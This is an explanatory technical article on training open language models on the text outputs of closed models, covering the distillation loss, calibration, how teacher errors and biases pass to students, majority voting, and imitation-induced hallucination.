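# Training Open Models on the Outputs of Closed Models: How Errors, Biases and Miscalibration Are Passed On

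## How a model is trained on a closed model's answers

Knowledge distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and costs less to run. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the teacher is often closed. The company that runs it lets customers send prompts and read replies, but does not release the model's weights (the numbers set during training), its training data or its full output probabilities. The student is typically an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further.

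Black-box distillation is the training of a student model using only the text that a teacher model returns. *SODA* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) describes distillation from the largest models as the main way to make capable small ones. But the basic procedure has no step that separates the teacher's correct answers from its wrong ones, so a student can learn the teacher's mistakes, political or commercial leanings and misplaced confidence along with its skills. The person training the student cannot look inside the teacher to check for these problems.

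### From prompts to a tested student

A builder first needs prompts. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, began with 175 instructions that people had written and answered. They showed examples of these to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and had it write similar instructions until they had 52,000, so the teacher shaped the questions as well as the answers. LMSYS's chatbot *Vicuna* (2023) was instead trained on about 70,000 conversations that people had held with ChatGPT and posted on a sharing site. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, spread 5,000 prompts over ten kinds of request, from coding to deliberately ambiguous questions. Hasan found that choosing prompts on which student and teacher disagreed did not consistently work better than a balanced random sample.

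Next the builder sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the replies. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and normally picks each at random, according to a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can get different answers. Storing several answers per prompt can improve the student a lot. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, used OpenAI's closed GPT-3 as the teacher and collected up to 64 worked solutions to each arithmetic question. On one test set, the accuracy of a student with 6.7 billion weights rose from 33% with one solution per question to 53% with 64.

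The next step is to filter the answers. Ho and colleagues kept a solution only if its final answer matched the known one. As they point out, a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, especially on multiple-choice questions, where a bad argument can still lead to the right option. This method also requires an answer key, which open-ended chat lacks. LMSYS removed inappropriate or low-quality conversations, but this will not catch a fluent factual mistake.

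The training step is supervised fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. The software shows the student a prompt and the teacher's answer, and adjusts the student's weights so that each token of the answer becomes more probable given the text before it. It usually doesn't train the student to predict the prompt's tokens. The process is cheap. Taori and colleagues spent under $500 on the teacher's text and under $100 on fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model from Meta. The fine-tuning took three hours on eight processors. LLaMA had already learned a great deal from its original training text, including some errors.

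Last, the builder tests the student on prompts that were not in its training data. Five members of the Alpaca team compared its answers with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the teacher's 89 times. Alpaca also gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, when it is Dodoma. A near-tie in a blind comparison is evidence that the student writes like its teacher, but rather weak evidence that it has the same knowledge.

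### Probabilities or text

Distillation is older than chatbots, and researchers first used it with teacher models whose internals they could access. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *KDFP*, trace it to work by Buciluă and colleagues in 2006, who used large models to label artificial data for small ones. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave it its present name and trained the student to match the teacher's full set of probabilities. They argued that the probabilities of the wrong answers carry information. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot, and the student can learn something from that ratio about which classes resemble each other.

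"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested this method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set. A small network made 146 when trained normally, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's probabilities. In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the data used for distillation. After they corrected a single setting, the small network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, even though it had never seen a 3 in training. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

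In white-box distillation, the student learns from an open teacher, which provides a probability for every possible token at every position. The student can also learn to match the teacher's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes along the way. Hasan lists what a black-box student lacks: the teacher's weights, hidden states, gradients, training data, the raw scores used to compute the probabilities, and the settings the service uses to pick tokens. The student usually gets one text per query. Some services also expose a few token probabilities, and some hide part of what the teacher wrote, such as its reasoning.

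Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wanted translation models small enough to run on a phone. They had the teacher translate the training sentences, then trained the student on those translations as if people had written them. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss in quality. The teacher was their own model, but the method needs only the teacher's text, so it works just as well on a closed model behind a paid interface. After Alpaca and Vicuna appeared in March 2023, it became the routine way to build small chatbots. In 2026, Chen and colleagues still call it the de facto standard, for teachers such as GPT-5 and Claude.

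### What the training loss rewards

Write p_T(y|x) for the probability that the teacher gives answer y to prompt x, and p_S(y|x) for the student's probability of the same answer. Fine-tuning lowers this quantity, the loss:

L = average of −log p_S(y|x) over answers y sampled from the teacher

The loss is small when the student gives high probability to what the teacher wrote. To see where it leads, split the term inside the average in two:

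−log p_S(y|x) = −log p_T(y|x) + log [p_T(y|x) / p_S(y|x)]

Averaged over the teacher's answers, the first part is the teacher's entropy, H(p_T), a measure of how varied its answers are. The second part is the forward KL divergence, a measure of how badly the student's probabilities cover what the teacher says. So:

L = H(p_T) + KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the same identity for a single token. Training the student cannot change the teacher's entropy, so it can only reduce the KL term, which is never negative and reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. By this measure, the best possible student gives every answer, right or wrong, exactly as often as the teacher does.

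Suppose that a teacher, asked for the capital of Tanzania, answers Dodoma 70% of the time and Dar es Salaam 30%. A student with the same probabilities has a loss of 0.61 (in natural logarithms), which is the teacher's entropy and the lowest loss possible. A student that answers Dodoma, the correct answer, 99% of the time has a higher loss of 1.39, even though it is right more often.

In practice, the student's target is the distribution that its training texts come from, which the builder has some control over. If the builder keeps only answers with the right final result, the target becomes the teacher's distribution among those answers, and this is how a filter removes faults. Kim and Rush trained their student on only the translation that the teacher's search ranked highest, so the training data represented the peak of the teacher's distribution and little of the rest. On average, that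 translation had 1.3% of the teacher's probability in their German task and 2.3% in their Thai task.

Real students also fall short of the optimum, because they see a limited number of answers and are often too small to match the teacher everywhere. The forward KL grows very large wherever the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher produces, so a small student minimizes it by spreading its probability widely. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, warn that the student can then put probability on tokens the teacher would rarely produce, which can cause hallucination (fluent invention). Even a flawless teacher would not prevent this error, because it arises in the student.

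### Letting the student write

During fine-tuning on teacher text, the student learns to continue what the teacher wrote. In use it continues its own text, so one early mistake can lead to a context that no training example covered. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result from imitation learning theory in which a small error rate at each step can produce a total error that grows with the square of the text's length. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write its own answers during training, which the teacher or a substitute then scores.

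Agarwal and colleagues trained students with a method that uses the teacher's probability for each token the student writes. They used Google's open T5 models, with a teacher of about 3 billion weights and students of 77 million to 800 million. The students improved 2.1 times as much as with the usual distillation methods on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. The method can't be used with a service that returns only text, because such a service doesn't supply the teacher's probabilities.

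In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 200,000 prompts from the closed GPT-5-Chat and trained a second model, a discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The discriminator's score was the student's reward, and the team trained the two models in alternation. GPT-4o graded the results on a scale where 50 means parity with GPT-4o itself. A student with 14 billion weights scored 50.0 before distillation, 50.6 after plain fine-tuning and 52.1 with the discriminator, against 51.7 for the teacher. On prompts from a different source, plain fine-tuning lowered the same student's score from 49.1 to 48.2, while the discriminator raised it to 50.4. These differences are small, and the team used the same GPT-4o score to help choose which version of each student to report, but the pattern held across all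 five students.

Chen and colleagues got comparable results about ten times faster by recording the student's answers once, before training, and then training the student to prefer the teacher's answers. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes another method, with GPT-5.2-chat as the closed teacher. It builds a checklist for each prompt from the differences between the teacher's answers and the student's, then uses the checklist to grade new attempts. None of these methods minimises the forward KL directly, so the identity above, which describes plain fine-tuning, applies to them only loosely.

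### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, and gets 80 of them right. The confidence may be a token probability, or it may be stated confidence, which is a number or phrase that the model writes in its answer. With a closed teacher, stated confidence is often the only kind available.

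The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into groups (bins) by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 for the first group and zero for the second. Each group holds half of the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

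The ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also reports average confidence minus average accuracy. This difference is positive for an overconfident model, and is +0.10 in the example. But overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another. If 80 of the 60%-confidence answers had been right, the difference would have been zero, while the ECE would have risen to 0.20. The ECE also depends on how many groups the tester chooses; *ConfidenceBench* uses ten, each covering an equal range of confidence.

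A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still not be useful. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a classifier is perfectly calibrated if it always outputs the overall frequency of the right label, even though that output gives no information about any particular case.

Guo and colleagues restate the standard result that this kind of loss is lowest, on average, only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Training on real-world answers therefore pulls a model towards calibrated probabilities. In black-box distillation, the answers come from the teacher, so the student learns the teacher's probabilities instead.

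### Why experiments use open stand-ins

To measure how closely a student has copied its teacher's probabilities, a researcher needs to know what those probabilities are. With a closed teacher, the researcher can only estimate them roughly by asking the same question many times, and even that fails for long answers because almost every sample is different. Most controlled studies therefore use an open-weight model in place of the closed teacher. The student receives only text, while the researcher has full access to the teacher for the measurements. Hasan's study of black-box distillation uses open Qwen and Llama models as teachers, and *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* uses an open Qwen teacher for its comparisons with methods that need token scores.

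Another difficulty is that a student may already have trained on its teacher's text before the experiment, which leaves no clean baseline for comparison. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) raises the suspicion that most leading models may already have learned from one another. Its controlled tests therefore use students distilled for the purpose, mostly with teacher and student from different American companies, because legal limits make earlier copying between them less likely. For example, OpenAI's terms already barred the use of its outputs to develop competing models when Alpaca appeared. The tests also include Qwen models, though the paper acknowledges that earlier distillation is harder to rule out for them.

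How well an open teacher can substitute for a closed one in experiments is mostly unknown. *Probing to Refine* (2026) offers one direct comparison. It used the closed Gemini-1.5-Pro as the teacher in its main experiments, then repeated them with the open Llama-3-70B after questions about relying on a proprietary model. The students' results were typically within one or two percentage points of each other. This suggests that an open substitute can give similar average accuracy, at least with this training method. But two students with the same accuracy can get quite different questions wrong, so the comparison doesn't show whether the two teachers passed on the same mistakes.

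## How random and systematic teacher errors reach the student

Whether a student picks up one of its teacher's mistakes depends partly on how regularly the teacher makes it. Random errors vary from one sample to the next, so combining several samples reduces them, but systematic errors recur in the same direction and remain. Linear regression is the simplest setting in which both appear, and there the student's expected error has an exact formula.

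### The student's error in linear regression

Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, consider a teacher that predicts a number from a list of features, such as the price of a house from its size and location. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Write θ_T for the teacher's weights and θ* for the true ones. Each time someone queries the teacher, it returns its prediction plus fresh random noise, which averages zero and has variance σ_T². The student is another linear model, and it chooses the weights that minimise the squared differences from the teacher's noisy answers. The true values used for testing carry noise of their own, with variance σ_η². The student's expected squared error is then:

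expected error = (1/n) ‖X_test(θ_T − θ*)‖² + σ_T² × (1/n) tr[X_test(XᵀX)⁻¹X_testᵀ] + σ_η²

Here X holds the features of the training prompts, X_test holds those of the n test cases, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.

The term containing θ_T − θ* is the systematic error, which is the average squared gap between what the teacher would predict without noise and the correct value. The student inherits all of it, and more querying doesn't lower it because it doesn't depend on the number of prompts or samples.

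The part with σ_T² comes from the teacher's sampling noise. If the test cases resemble the training prompts, the matrix expression is roughly d/m, where d is the number of features and m is the number of prompts. Cui and Pei prove that averaging k answers to each prompt divides the noise variance by k, so this part is about σ_T² × d/(mk) and shrinks with more prompts or more samples per prompt. The last part, σ_η², is noise in the test data, which even a perfect model could not predict.

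Suppose there are 10 features and 1,000 prompts, the teacher's noise variance is 4, its squared distance from the truth is 0.5 and the data noise is 1. The teacher's noise adds 4 × 10/1,000 = 0.04 to the student's expected error, which is 0.5 + 0.04 + 1 = 1.54. Averaging five answers per prompt reduces the teacher-noise term to 0.008 and the total to 1.508, as does using five times as many prompts with one answer each. But more answers from this teacher can't bring the expected error below 1.5, of which 0.5 is the teacher's systematic error.

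A student can imitate its teacher more and more closely without getting better at the task, so watching its training would not reveal the teacher's systematic errors. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, studied small non-linear networks in which the correct answer depends partly on a factor that the teacher cannot represent. They proved that strengthening this factor does not change the student's learning or its distance from the teacher, but keeps increasing its distance from the truth.

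### From regression to language models

Cui and Pei tested these results on the Boston Housing data, which has 506 records of house prices. They gave the teacher noise with a variance from zero to twice that of the prices, and trained 1,000 students at each level. The variance between students grew roughly in proportion to the teacher's noise variance with linear models, and faster with neural networks. More noise made the students less accurate in both cases, and averaging two teacher answers per input was much better than using one.

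The paper's language-model test used an open teacher, GPT-2 fine-tuned on biomedical questions, and ten students that started from the smaller DistilGPT2. The test scored each student by how similar its answers were to the reference answers, as measured by a separate model that turns text into vectors. The average score was 0.319 when students trained on one teacher answer per question, 0.346 with three answers and 0.353 with five. A variant that the paper calls averaging reached 0.352 with three answers and 0.365 with five. These gains are modest, and the measure is loose because an answer can closely resemble the reference and still get the key fact wrong.

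The variance between students rose slightly, from 0.015 with one answer to 0.017 with five, whereas in the linear theorem it falls. One possible reason is that language-model students also differ for reasons unrelated to the teacher's noise. In a separate test, Cui and Pei found that small random changes to a student's starting weights could make the trained students differ substantially. They also report a fall in "systematic noise", but they use this term for how much more the student's answers vary than those of a model fine-tuned directly on the reference answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the teacher's repeated mistakes became rarer.

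A regression student predicts an average, so the teacher's noise averages out as the number of prompts grows. A language-model student instead learns the teacher's whole distribution of answers, so more data helps it reproduce the teacher's rate of random mistakes more exactly. Removing these mistakes requires combining or selecting answers, either before training or when using the student.

### What a majority vote does

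Suppose that a builder asks a closed teacher each question five times and trains the student on the majority answer. Each question has one right answer and one tempting wrong one. On questions of type R, the teacher is right in 70% of samples. On type S, it gives the same wrong answer in 90%. The majority is right when at least three of the five samples are right, which for type R has probability

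10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

For type S, the same calculation with 0.1 in place of 0.7 and 0.9 in place of 0.3 gives about 0.009. Larger votes push the two types further apart:

| Samples per question | Type R: majority right | Type S: majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 10% |
| 5 | 84% | 0.9% |
| 11 | 92% | 0.03% |

So voting reduces random error but makes systematic error more consistent. Without the vote, one in ten training answers on type S would have been correct, and a student could have learned to give the right answer occasionally. With the vote, fewer than one in a hundred are correct. If half of the questions are of each type, the average accuracy of the training data still rises from 40% to 42%, so the builder may not notice that accuracy on type S has fallen.

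Keeping only unanimous answers would be worse. All five samples agree on 59% of type S questions but only 17% of type R questions, so 78% of the answers kept would be wrong.

Real models show a similar pattern on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) drew 64 samples from each of two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 198 graduate-level science questions. Compared with a single sample, a majority vote lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the chance of a right answer rose a lot on a few questions. Both models are weak on this four-option test, where guessing gets 25%. A stronger teacher would presumably have fewer questions of type S.

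But a stronger teacher's remaining errors may be more systematic. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as self-consistent if a model gave the same wrong answer, however worded, in all 15 random samples and in its most likely response. Among open Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples on a set of science questions, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

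Reasoning before answering has a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used open Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the weights. In all ten comparisons of model size and test, switching it on made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For the 8-billion-weight model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. But the share of problems on which the model was right in fewer than half of its samples fell from an average of 37% to 14%. A builder who switches to a reasoning teacher can therefore expect far fewer errors, but voting is less likely to remove those that remain.

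Another model can help to expose these errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The teacher's own samples do not reveal these errors, so methods that estimate and remove a teacher's bias need outside information, such as some trusted answers.

### Planting errors in the teacher

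In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted known mistakes in teachers and measured how quickly students acquired them. They used open models from the Qwen3, Qwen3.5, Llama and Olmo 3 families. The main task was to score eight products or customer reviews and return a list with one entry for each. The team fine-tuned the teachers on lists, about one in five of which stopped after the seventh entry. The teachers then stopped early in 19–22% of their samples. Before distillation, the students had made this mistake in at most one of 808 samples.

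Other teachers repeated an item's ID in 19–20% of samples. For a database-query task, the team built one teacher that added text after the query (14% of samples) and another whose queries requested the wrong number of results (13%). They also varied the rate of the early-stopping error in Qwen3 teachers from 2% to 78%.

The team compared two forms of on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the training text. One lowered the forward KL at each token. The other lowered the reverse KL, KL(p_S ‖ p_T), which averages over what the student writes instead of what the teacher would write. As a reference, they also fine-tuned students on text from the teacher. The on-policy runs lasted 42 training steps and the reference runs 71. The last three columns give the rise in the student's error rate, in percentage points:

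| Planted error and student | Teacher's error rate | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Fine-tuning on teacher text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stop, Qwen3 | 19.4% | under 0.05 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Early stop, Llama | 21.8% | 0 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Early stop, Olmo 3 | 20.8% | 0 | 23.4 | 20.0 |
| Repeated ID, Qwen3 | 20.1% | 0 | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Repeated ID, Llama | 18.8% | 0 | 14.3 | 21.3 |

The two database errors followed the same pattern, although forward KL passed on the wrong number of results only with more training or more prompts that called for the decision. Students trained with reverse KL learned other things in this time, so a general failure to learn does not explain the difference.

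Li and colleagues trace it to how often the student already makes the mistake. Take a choice between a wrong token and a right one, where the teacher picks the wrong one with probability q and the student with probability p. In their simplified analysis, each visit to this choice pushes the student towards the mistake in proportion to:

- forward KL: q − p
- reverse KL: p(1 − p) × [logit(q) − logit(p)], where logit(p) = log[p/(1 − p)]

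When the teacher makes the error with probability q = 0.2 and the student with probability p = 0.0007, forward KL pushes the student toward the error about fifty times as strongly as reverse KL does. A student that almost never makes the error gets almost no training on it under reverse KL, however often the teacher makes it. When the reverse-KL update at the one choice where the error occurs was enlarged to the size of the forward-KL update, with nothing else changed, the student acquired the error in both teacher–student pairs tested. The formula predicts the speed of learning poorly, however, and is used only to predict its direction and end point.

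Both objectives are lowest when the student matches the teacher, so reverse KL can delay the error without preventing it. Over 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs learned to stop early about as often as the teacher. Even a slight existing tendency to stop early was enough to remove the delay. In a Qwen3 student that already stopped early in 0.11% of its samples, the rate rose by 11.7 percentage points within 42 steps.

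These on-policy methods need the teacher's token probabilities, or at least its choice of next token, throughout the student's text, which a text-only service doesn't supply. The fine-tuning results carry over to text-only training, and in those the student picked up the error at about the teacher's own rate, as the forward-KL identity predicts. Fine-tuning the same clean Qwen3 student for only 42 steps raised its error rate by 10 points at the learning rate used for reverse KL, and by 19 points at ten times that learning rate. Builders who fine-tune on a closed teacher's text therefore shouldn't count on the delay seen with reverse KL.

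The evaluation method also affects whether these errors are detected. Developers often test models with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token, so an error with a 20% probability at one choice never appears. The Qwen3 students produced almost perfect lists under greedy decoding but made the teacher's mistake in about a fifth of their random samples. Greedy tests did detect some damage in the Llama and Olmo 3 students, but they are unreliable for this purpose. Li and colleagues recommend also checking sampled outputs.

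### Why a student can beat its teacher

Greedy decoding can also make a student better than its teacher. When the teacher's mistakes are random, the right answer is usually still the most probable one, so a student that always gives its most probable answer avoids many of the mistakes it has learned.

Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. At temperature 1, the model follows its probabilities. At temperature τ, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one, so a low temperature makes the most likely answer even more likely. Suppose a student has copied the teacher's probabilities on types R and S perfectly and answers with a single token. At temperature 1, it is right 70% of the time on R and 10% on S. At temperature 0.5, it is right 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²) = 84% of the time on R and 0.1²/(0.1² + 0.9²) = 1.2% on S, almost the same as with a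 vote of five.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when a student can outperform the source of its training data. They proved that if all the experts in a mixture answer the same mix of questions, a student that copies the mixture exactly and samples at temperature 1 can never beat the best expert. If the data comes from a single expert who answers correctly except for picking answers at random at some fixed rate, the student always beats that expert when sampled at a low enough temperature.

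They tested the idea on chess, with human players as the teachers. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. Both played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating, which the team links to less variety in the data.

Training on text from varied sources helps because different sources make different mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated text from 100 simulated experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, with independent errors. A GPT-2 student trained on this text got over 80% of the facts right under greedy decoding, but close to 20% at temperature 1. Abreu and colleagues note that real non-experts often share misconceptions, and a majority of them would then be wrong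 together. Samples from a single closed teacher similarly share its systematic errors.

Some reported wins over a teacher may also come from an uneven comparison. A student sampled at low temperature may beat a teacher sampled at temperature 1, but the teacher would improve at low temperature too. A fair test uses the same temperature for both models.

A student can also outperform its teacher by failing to learn some of the teacher's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a GPT-4-level model, trained only on the predictions of a GPT-2-level model, recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that this happens when the student cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional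 errors. That is more plausible for scattered mistakes than for ones that follow a simple rule, because a capable student can learn the rule.

In simple models, the student can improve greatly on its teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) found cases in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to about a hundredth. It also found cases in which the student doesn't improve on the teacher at all, depending on the task and on when training stops. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found that when data are plentiful, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training, but that training for too long can undo some of the gain.

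These results mostly concern students that are more capable than their teachers. A small open model trained on a large closed one is usually less capable than its teacher, and has less ability of its own to draw on when the teacher is wrong. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) studies linear regression with many features and shows that a strong student can suppress much of the teacher's noise in directions that the student has not itself learned. But where the teacher misses part of the true pattern, even a strong student has to discard information it could have learned in order to agree with the teacher, and this limits how well it can perform.

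## What imitation teaches and what it leaves out

A student can also be wrong where its teacher was right. If it lacks the knowledge or capacity to answer correctly, it may learn only how the teacher's answers sound.

### ChatGPT's early imitators

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of text from ChatGPT. Most of the text came from conversations that users had posted online.

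About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the students' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. More imitation data barely raised the ratings, but starting from a larger model did raise them.

The factual tests looked much worse. Natural Questions is a test of short factual questions, on which ChatGPT scored 31%. The team tried the broad mix of conversations and, separately, 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test:

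| Starting model | Before imitation | After broad conversations | After targeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA 13B | 20% | 15% | 27% |

LLaMA picked up ChatGPT's style almost completely. On questions that ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time before training and 81% after training on 150 million tokens. When ChatGPT answered the same questions again, it used a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of LLaMA's answers before training and 98% after, the same as for ChatGPT. In one example, the trained LLaMA explained the difference between two machine-learning methods with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but got the content completely wrong.

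The student's score could have fallen from 17% to 10% without any loss of facts. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match, so a student that answers conversationally can lose points for a correct answer. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the fall to a mismatch between the conversational training text and the tests. But the broad data also brought no gains on a multiple-choice knowledge test or a coding test. The gains from the targeted questions probably came mostly from better use of facts LLaMA had already learned, since 6,000 short answers can't contain much of ChatGPT's knowledge.

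### What reasoning text added

The 2023 paper concluded that only better starting models or an unwieldy amount of imitation data could close the gap. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used both, fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from an open teacher model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. On AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, the student with 7 billion weights solved 55.5% of the problems in a single attempt, and the one with 32 billion solved 72.6%. Even the student with 1.5 billion weights did better at mathematics than the non-reasoning models in the comparison.

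So plain fine-tuning on a teacher's text can pass on problem-solving skill as well as style, which the 2023 experiments gave little reason to expect. The amount of text seems to matter most for small students. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared DeepSeek's students with Qwen models fine-tuned on s1K, a small curated set of long solutions whose original version came from a closed Gemini model. At 1.5 billion weights, the s1K student scored 43% on a set of mathematics problems and DeepSeek's scored 82%. At 32 billion, they scored 87% and 91%. The teachers and some of the starting models also differed, so the amount of text may not explain the whole gap.

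Single scores on such tests are also noisy. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), the AIME 2024 score of DeepSeek's smallest student model ranged from 18.3% to 36.7% when only the random seed changed.

Reasoning text helps with mathematics because the student can learn to carry out the steps itself. It helps less with facts the student has never stored, such as a date of birth.

### Why true answers can teach guessing

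Leo Gao argued in his 2021 post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* that a model trained to copy people who know more than it does will become miscalibrated. Gudibande and colleagues gave a similar warning about imitating a better model.

Suppose a teacher model answers every question of some kind correctly and never outputs "I don't know". A student model trained on its answers can answer 60% of new questions of that kind, but for the rest it can only narrow the answer down to ten equally likely names. For those questions, the student's expected loss is lowest when it gives each name a probability of 10% and "I don't know" a probability of zero, because the teacher never outputs it. Out of 100 new questions, the student gets 64 right on average and presents false answers as fact for the other 36, although every answer in its training data was true.

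In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of unfamiliar facts without a teacher model. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on correct answers drawn from the database Wikidata. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question 170 times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They varied the share of unknown facts in the training set.

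The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the team stopped training at the point of best accuracy on separate questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had memorised them all and had become worse at other questions. This equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all training facts) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all training facts)

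If half of the training facts are unknown to the model, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4 points. With such a training set, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 passes. With only unknown facts in the training set, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. On questions the model had answered reliably before fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

Two results fit the guessing explanation. Training on one kind of unknown fact, such as where places are, also hurt answers to other kinds of question, such as who founded a company. And when Gekhman and colleagues replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know", training for longer did not reduce accuracy on the questions the model answered. At the early stop, the model that could abstain gave wrong answers to 22% of all questions instead of 57%, though its right answers also fell, from 43% to 36%. *Unfamiliar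 Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) adds that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers given in its unfamiliar training examples.

### A competing explanation

Gekhman's study covered only one model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. Accuracy on facts that the model could already recall, and that were not in the training set, peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 new facts. When the training set left out the new facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

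The team then tested whether guessing caused the damage by teaching a model to assign countries to invented places. Some places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, training on the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on the identifiers lowered it by at most 4. If the damage came from a habit of answering without knowledge, or from the model running out of capacity, the identifiers should also have caused a large drop.

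Kaplan and colleagues therefore favour interference between similar names. In their simplified model of memory, learning a new fact changes the score of each possible answer about an old subject by:

change = learning rate × effect on that answer × overlap between the two subjects' internal representations

When a model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, it also becomes more likely to place Milan there, because it represents the two names similarly. With 10,000 facts per condition, the loss rose steadily with this similarity, from 2.1 points for pure identifiers to 10.3 for realistic names.

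This is good evidence about why a student forgets facts, but it doesn't rule out guessing. The model could already answer all the test questions, whereas the guessing argument is mainly about questions it can't answer. A student could easily have both problems.

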